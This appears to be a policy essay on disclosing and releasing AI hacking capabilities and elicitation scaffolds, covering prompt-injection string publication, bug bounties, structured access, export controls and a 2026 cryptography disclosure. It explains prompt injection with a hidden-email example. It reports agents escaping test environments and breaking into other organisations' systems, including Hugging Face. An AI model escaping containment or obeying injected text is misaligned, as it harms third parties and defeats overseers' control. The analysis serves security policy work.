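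Happe and colleagues call responsible disclosure "practically infeasible" for hacking agents in general. The maker of an exploit for one product can wait to publish until the vendor has released a patch, or even until users have installed it. Happe and colleagues argue that building an agent is more like teaching students how to test networks, and a teacher can't warn every company a student might one day attack. They are right about the owners of possible targets, but when a company hosts the model, the researcher can warn that company, and it can act.

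Manufacturers can also ignore a warning. *An Ethics Assignment for Cybersecurity courses* (Houshmand, 2019) uses a case by the ethicist Shannon Vallor about Anthony Rose, who tested 16 brands of Bluetooth door lock in 2016. Twelve had severe weaknesses, and an attacker could open some of them from half a mile away. Only one of the manufacturers Rose contacted responded. Another shut down its website but kept selling its lock on Amazon. Rose presented the results at the DefCon hacker conference. An AI company that ignored a report about a hosted model would deserve similar public disclosure, but publishing a method for an open-weight model pressures a developer who can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

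The private warning should not wait for a fix. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) treats sending a private report, adding recipients, publishing an advisory and issuing an emergency notice as separate decisions with separate requirements. A private report needs credible observations and one responsible person's approval, while a public advisory needs stronger evidence and several people's signatures. If attacks seem imminent, the person on call can send a notice with fewer details.

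Syed and Khan wrote a program to enforce these rules and tested it on 675 invented requests. It allowed the 25 valid ones and refused the other 650, which is evidence that the program follows the rules but not that the rules reduce attacks. Separating private disclosure from publication is still useful for elicitation, because a researcher can tell a developer on the first day that its model is more dangerous than its tests suggest and decide about publication later.

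### Zero-days or Metasploit modules?

In November 2025 two security writers, Disesdi Susanna Cox and Daniel Miessler, disagreed about publishing prompt-injection strings. A prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. For example, hidden text in an email might tell an AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Prompt injection attacks a product built around a model, so it isn't elicitation, but both exploit something that nobody knows how to patch completely.

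*Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025) quotes Cox's objection to security testers who post libraries of prompt injection strings online. She argues that a developer who blocks one string, or 50,000, leaves a nearly infinite number of variations that still work. An attacker can keep altering a published string until a variation gets through, so in her view publication helps attackers without giving defenders a fix.

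Miessler thought the best version of this argument was that the strings are more like zero-days than Metasploit modules. Security researchers agree that people shouldn't publish a zero-day immediately, and a string that no patch can stop might seem to deserve at least as much caution.

But Miessler rejected the comparison, arguing that defenders can block some attacks even if they can't block all, and that a reduction of 50% to 90% is worth having. Large-scale attackers have long known how to generate variations automatically, and a model can now write a program to do it from a single request. Miessler added that the testers he knows publish general techniques but keep private the exact strings that worked against a customer.

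Miessler also had a system of 64 AI agents research and debate whether releasing attack tools helps attackers or defenders more. He called the results mixed but thought they favoured defenders. This is weak evidence because it comes from a debate between AI agents. In Kenna's records of real attacks, attackers had the advantage when exploit code came out before the patch.

The comparison with zero-days fails on Cox's own premise. Researchers keep a zero-day secret because they expect a patch, and they can publish once it arrives. If no patch will ever come, they have to keep the string secret indefinitely, which protects very little if attackers can generate their own.

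Metasploit is also an imperfect comparison. An administrator whose server fails a Metasploit test can often install a patch and test again. The owner of an AI assistant that fails a prompt injection test can't patch the model, but can remove the assistant's permission to send email. That fixes the one product, so an injection string that works against a particular company's assistant is a good candidate for coordinated disclosure. A general technique has no such fix, and the decision to publish it depends on how many attackers already know it and how much partial defences help.

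How much a filter helps depends on how often an attacker can try. If a filter stops 90% of injections, an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice them, so a filter does better than this against some attackers. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model at home can try new prompts or scaffolds as often as they like without anyone noticing.

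### Would an elicitation finding count as a flaw?

Researchers who want to warn a developer often don't know where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems that developers, security organisations and incident databases run for reporting problems with AI. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. The recipients did not normally pass reports on, so someone who found a flaw in many companies' models had to report it to each one separately.

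Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to connect these systems. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to design it. A researcher fills in one form, which produces a standard report and can send it to several developers and coordinators at once. Researchers can also download the report and send it themselves. The form would make it much easier to report a method that works on any model. Researchers would still have to choose the recipients carefully, because some are incident databases, and a dangerous scaffold does not belong in a public database.

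Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Some elicitation findings would fit this definition. Moonshot said that it did not want its open-weight model to extend the frontier of hacking ability, so a scaffold that made the model extend it would violate a stated policy. A scaffold that makes a model better at chemistry homework would not be a flaw. In cases between these, whether a finding counts as a flaw depends largely on whether the developer has said what its model must not be able to do.

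Bug bounties, in which companies pay for reports of flaws, have narrower rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Policies that addressed a particular kind of AI flaw accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) 90% of the time, prompt injection 71% of the time, and jailbreaks only 27% of the time.

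An elicitation finding is even less like an ordinary security flaw than a jailbreak is, since the model may not be breaking any rule. Most bounty programmes would presumably reject it. A researcher with a new scaffold would need to reach the companies that build models, which are at least more likely than other AI companies to specify what they accept.

Rejection also gives the researcher a reason to publish. A bounty gives the finder of a software flaw some reward for waiting. Somebody who has spent months on a scaffold and can't get paid for reporting it will want credit instead, and the usual way to get credit is to publish. AI companies could change this cheaply by paying for reports of dangerous capabilities in hosted models that their own tests missed.

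### From a score to a full tool

Researchers can also limit how much they release, and the smallest useful release is a score. In 2023 ARC Evals reported how many of its agents had completed each test task but withheld the agents' details. Readers learned roughly what the models could do, but they could not repeat the tests or tell how much more the models could have done with a better scaffold.

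A researcher can also describe a method without releasing the code. Houshmand recounts how this happened by accident with Meatpistol, a tool that produced new malware for security tests in seconds instead of days. Its makers, two members of the Salesforce team that tests the company's own systems by attacking them, planned to present it at DefCon in 2017 and then publish the code so that other testers could improve it.

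Shortly before the talk, a Salesforce executive told the two employees giving it not to release the code, and then to cancel the talk, which the company had already approved. They gave the talk anyway, and Salesforce fired them. The code stayed private. Skilled programmers in the audience may have learned enough to build something similar, but people who could only have run the finished tool didn't get it. Giving the talk while withholding the code may have been a reasonable compromise, but the company could have agreed to it months earlier and avoided firing the two employees.

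The next step is to release code, which can help attackers a little or a lot. In *HackWorld*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) published a framework that tests whether agents can break into 36 deliberately vulnerable web applications by using a computer's screen. The best model they tried solved four. The framework measures an agent without making it much better at hacking, so it gives attackers little help. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, plan to release code that makes agents better at hacking and to withhold only the exploits, which will lose their value sooner than the code.

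A developer can also release a complete tool to a limited group, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview when it started Project Glasswing in April 2026. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic was adding more partners by June.

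The Glasswing partners had a head start of about two months. Anthropic released a Mythos-based model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June with some safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Maintainers still had most of the reported flaws to fix. How much the short head start mattered depends on how well the safeguards worked.

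OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers because the model had reached what the company calls a "critical" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Both companies were restricting a model that runs on computers they control, so they can monitor how a partner uses it and cut off access. A scaffold is usually a small set of text files that a vetted user can copy in seconds. To keep comparable control, its author would have to run it on a server and let approved people send it tasks. This is a form of what Shevlane calls structured access, in which people use a dangerous capability through an interface that its owner can monitor. Running a server costs more than posting a file, and a university team may not be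 able to afford it for long.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) proposes basing access to hacking agents on their measured ability. Developers would test each version of an agent on standard exercises and assign it to a tier that determines where and how it may operate. The agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, which are realistic copies of computer systems cut off from the internet. Developers would then use the agents' discoveries to train other agents that can only detect and repair flaws, and would release these defensive agents to everyone.

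The last part of the proposal is the most attractive, because owners would get the benefit without the attack tool. The tiers are harder to make work. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that current tests leave out important parts of an attack, such as combining several exploits and controlling machines after a break-in, so an agent could score low and still be dangerous. A tier can also go out of date, because newer models can make an old scaffold far more powerful, as they did with Cochise. An author who had already released the scaffold under a low tier could not move it to a higher one.

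Cyber ranges can also fail to contain agents. According to Happe and colleagues, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

| | Evaluators only | Vetted users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | – | – | ARC Evals' results in 2023 |
| Method in words | Lessons that AISI's teams share with each other | – | The Meatpistol talk |
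| Code | – | – | HackWorld's tests, and the scaffold that Kang and colleagues promise to release |
| Full tool | – | Project Glasswing, Astra's strongest hacking abilities, Cobalt Strike | Metasploit, Cochise, CyberEvolver |

Examples probably exist for some of the blank cells, but outsiders don't hear about them because people who exchange methods privately have no reason to announce it. The table also doesn't show how unequal the rows are. A two-sentence explanation of a simple method may be more useful to an attacker than a thousand lines of code for a complicated one.

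### What restriction costs

Vetting buyers does not keep a tool from criminals if they can copy it. Criminals use cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, for example, even though its vendor vets buyers. A scaffold would be easier to copy because it has no licence check to crack, so restricting its release would mainly hinder honest people who obey the restriction.

Some of them may need the tool urgently. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate. Happe and colleagues report that Opus refused because of its safeguards against hacking, so Hugging Face used a capable open-weight model that another developer had published without such limits. A small firm in the same position might not have had the staff or computers to run that model.

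A vetting scheme that asks for an employer or a record of past work would also shut out newcomers who are still learning the trade from public code. Nationality can matter too, since most leading closed models come from American or Chinese companies. Happe and colleagues note that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, so a developer may be unable to admit more defenders even if it wants to.

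Restricting release makes results harder to check, some more than others. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), compares two attacks that Anthropic found with AI. One broke a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in a few hours. Anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers the secret key. The other was a subtle improvement on earlier attacks against AES, a widely used cipher. Checking it takes experts, even with a computer-verified proof, because someone has to confirm that the proof proves the right statement.

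A trusted evaluator can run a hacking scaffold in private and see whether it breaks into a test network. But the claim that it adds 14 points to a model's score depends on what it was compared with and how much computation each side had. Fan and colleagues found that the specialist scaffolds they tested often did worse than a minimal agent, and they could establish this only because they could run the scaffolds. If the developers had published only scores, evaluators might still believe that all of these scaffolds worked well, and withholding the scaffolds would not have hindered attackers.

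### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments can also impose restrictions, as they tried to do with attack tools. In December 2013 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate export controls on weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, added "intrusion software" to their list. The definition covered software that extracts data or modifies "the standard execution path of a program" so that outside instructions can run. Bratus, Arce and colleagues (2014) objected in *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering Textbooks* that this described ordinary programs.

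Debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes, do that. The rule exempted debuggers by name, but Bratus and colleagues pointed out that many defensive programs use the same techniques without being debuggers. BlackICE Defender, an early Windows firewall, protected a computer by inserting itself into the core of the operating system, a method that attackers later rediscovered. The officials had tried to define a weapon by how it works, but attack and defence tools often work in the same way.

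The rules could also have made routine cooperation illegal, such as sending details of a flaw to a vendor in another country. Researchers, bug-bounty companies and large vendors protested between 2015 and 2017. According to Happe and colleagues, the United States declined to apply the controls as first written, and the member countries narrowed them to allow ordinary security work.

A law on elicitation methods would face the same difficulty. A definition covering software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps would include every programming agent on sale. If the law instead covered anything that improves a model's score on hacking exercises, it would include Claude Code, which has outdone a specialist security framework on such exercises. A researcher or company deciding about one scaffold can test what that scaffold does and doesn't need a general definition.

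Vague laws can also discourage people who are never prosecuted. Germany and the UK passed laws against "hacking tools" under an international treaty on cybercrime. In 2014, Bratus and colleagues knew of no security researcher prosecuted under these laws, but reported that they had made researchers more cautious.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic openly described its attacks on HAWK and AES. According to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AES attack worked only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher, and neither attack affected systems in use.

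On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

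The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no single vendor can patch them. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which was designed to withstand quantum computers and relies on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to adopt it immediately. Adoption will be slow because every organisation has to replace its own systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, expect to need until the middle of 2027 to finish, though their most critical systems will be ready sooner.

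The case for delay is much stronger here than for most elicitation methods, because defenders have something definite to do and can do it without knowing the attack, as long as they believe it is real. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, calling the discovery new and valid. He also said it posed no immediate threat. People outside the companies and governments have to take this on trust.

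Others may discover the secret before everyone has switched. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Rivals can also learn from the companies' announcement that there is something to find, though it gives few clues about where to look.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and considers responsible disclosure essential when people need time to protect systems already in use. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself. She argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, because nobody can assume mathematical results will stay inside one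 country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and has an interest in more work on cryptography, but the independent discoveries support her point.

The joint statement cites Goldwasser's article, and the companies are following part of her advice by continuing to test their models on cryptography. She also credits the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open inquiry and independent review. Outside researchers can't review an unpublished method or use it to find related weaknesses in the replacement. Project Zero tells vendors when it will publish, but Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date, so other cryptographers don't know whether they will ever see the methods.
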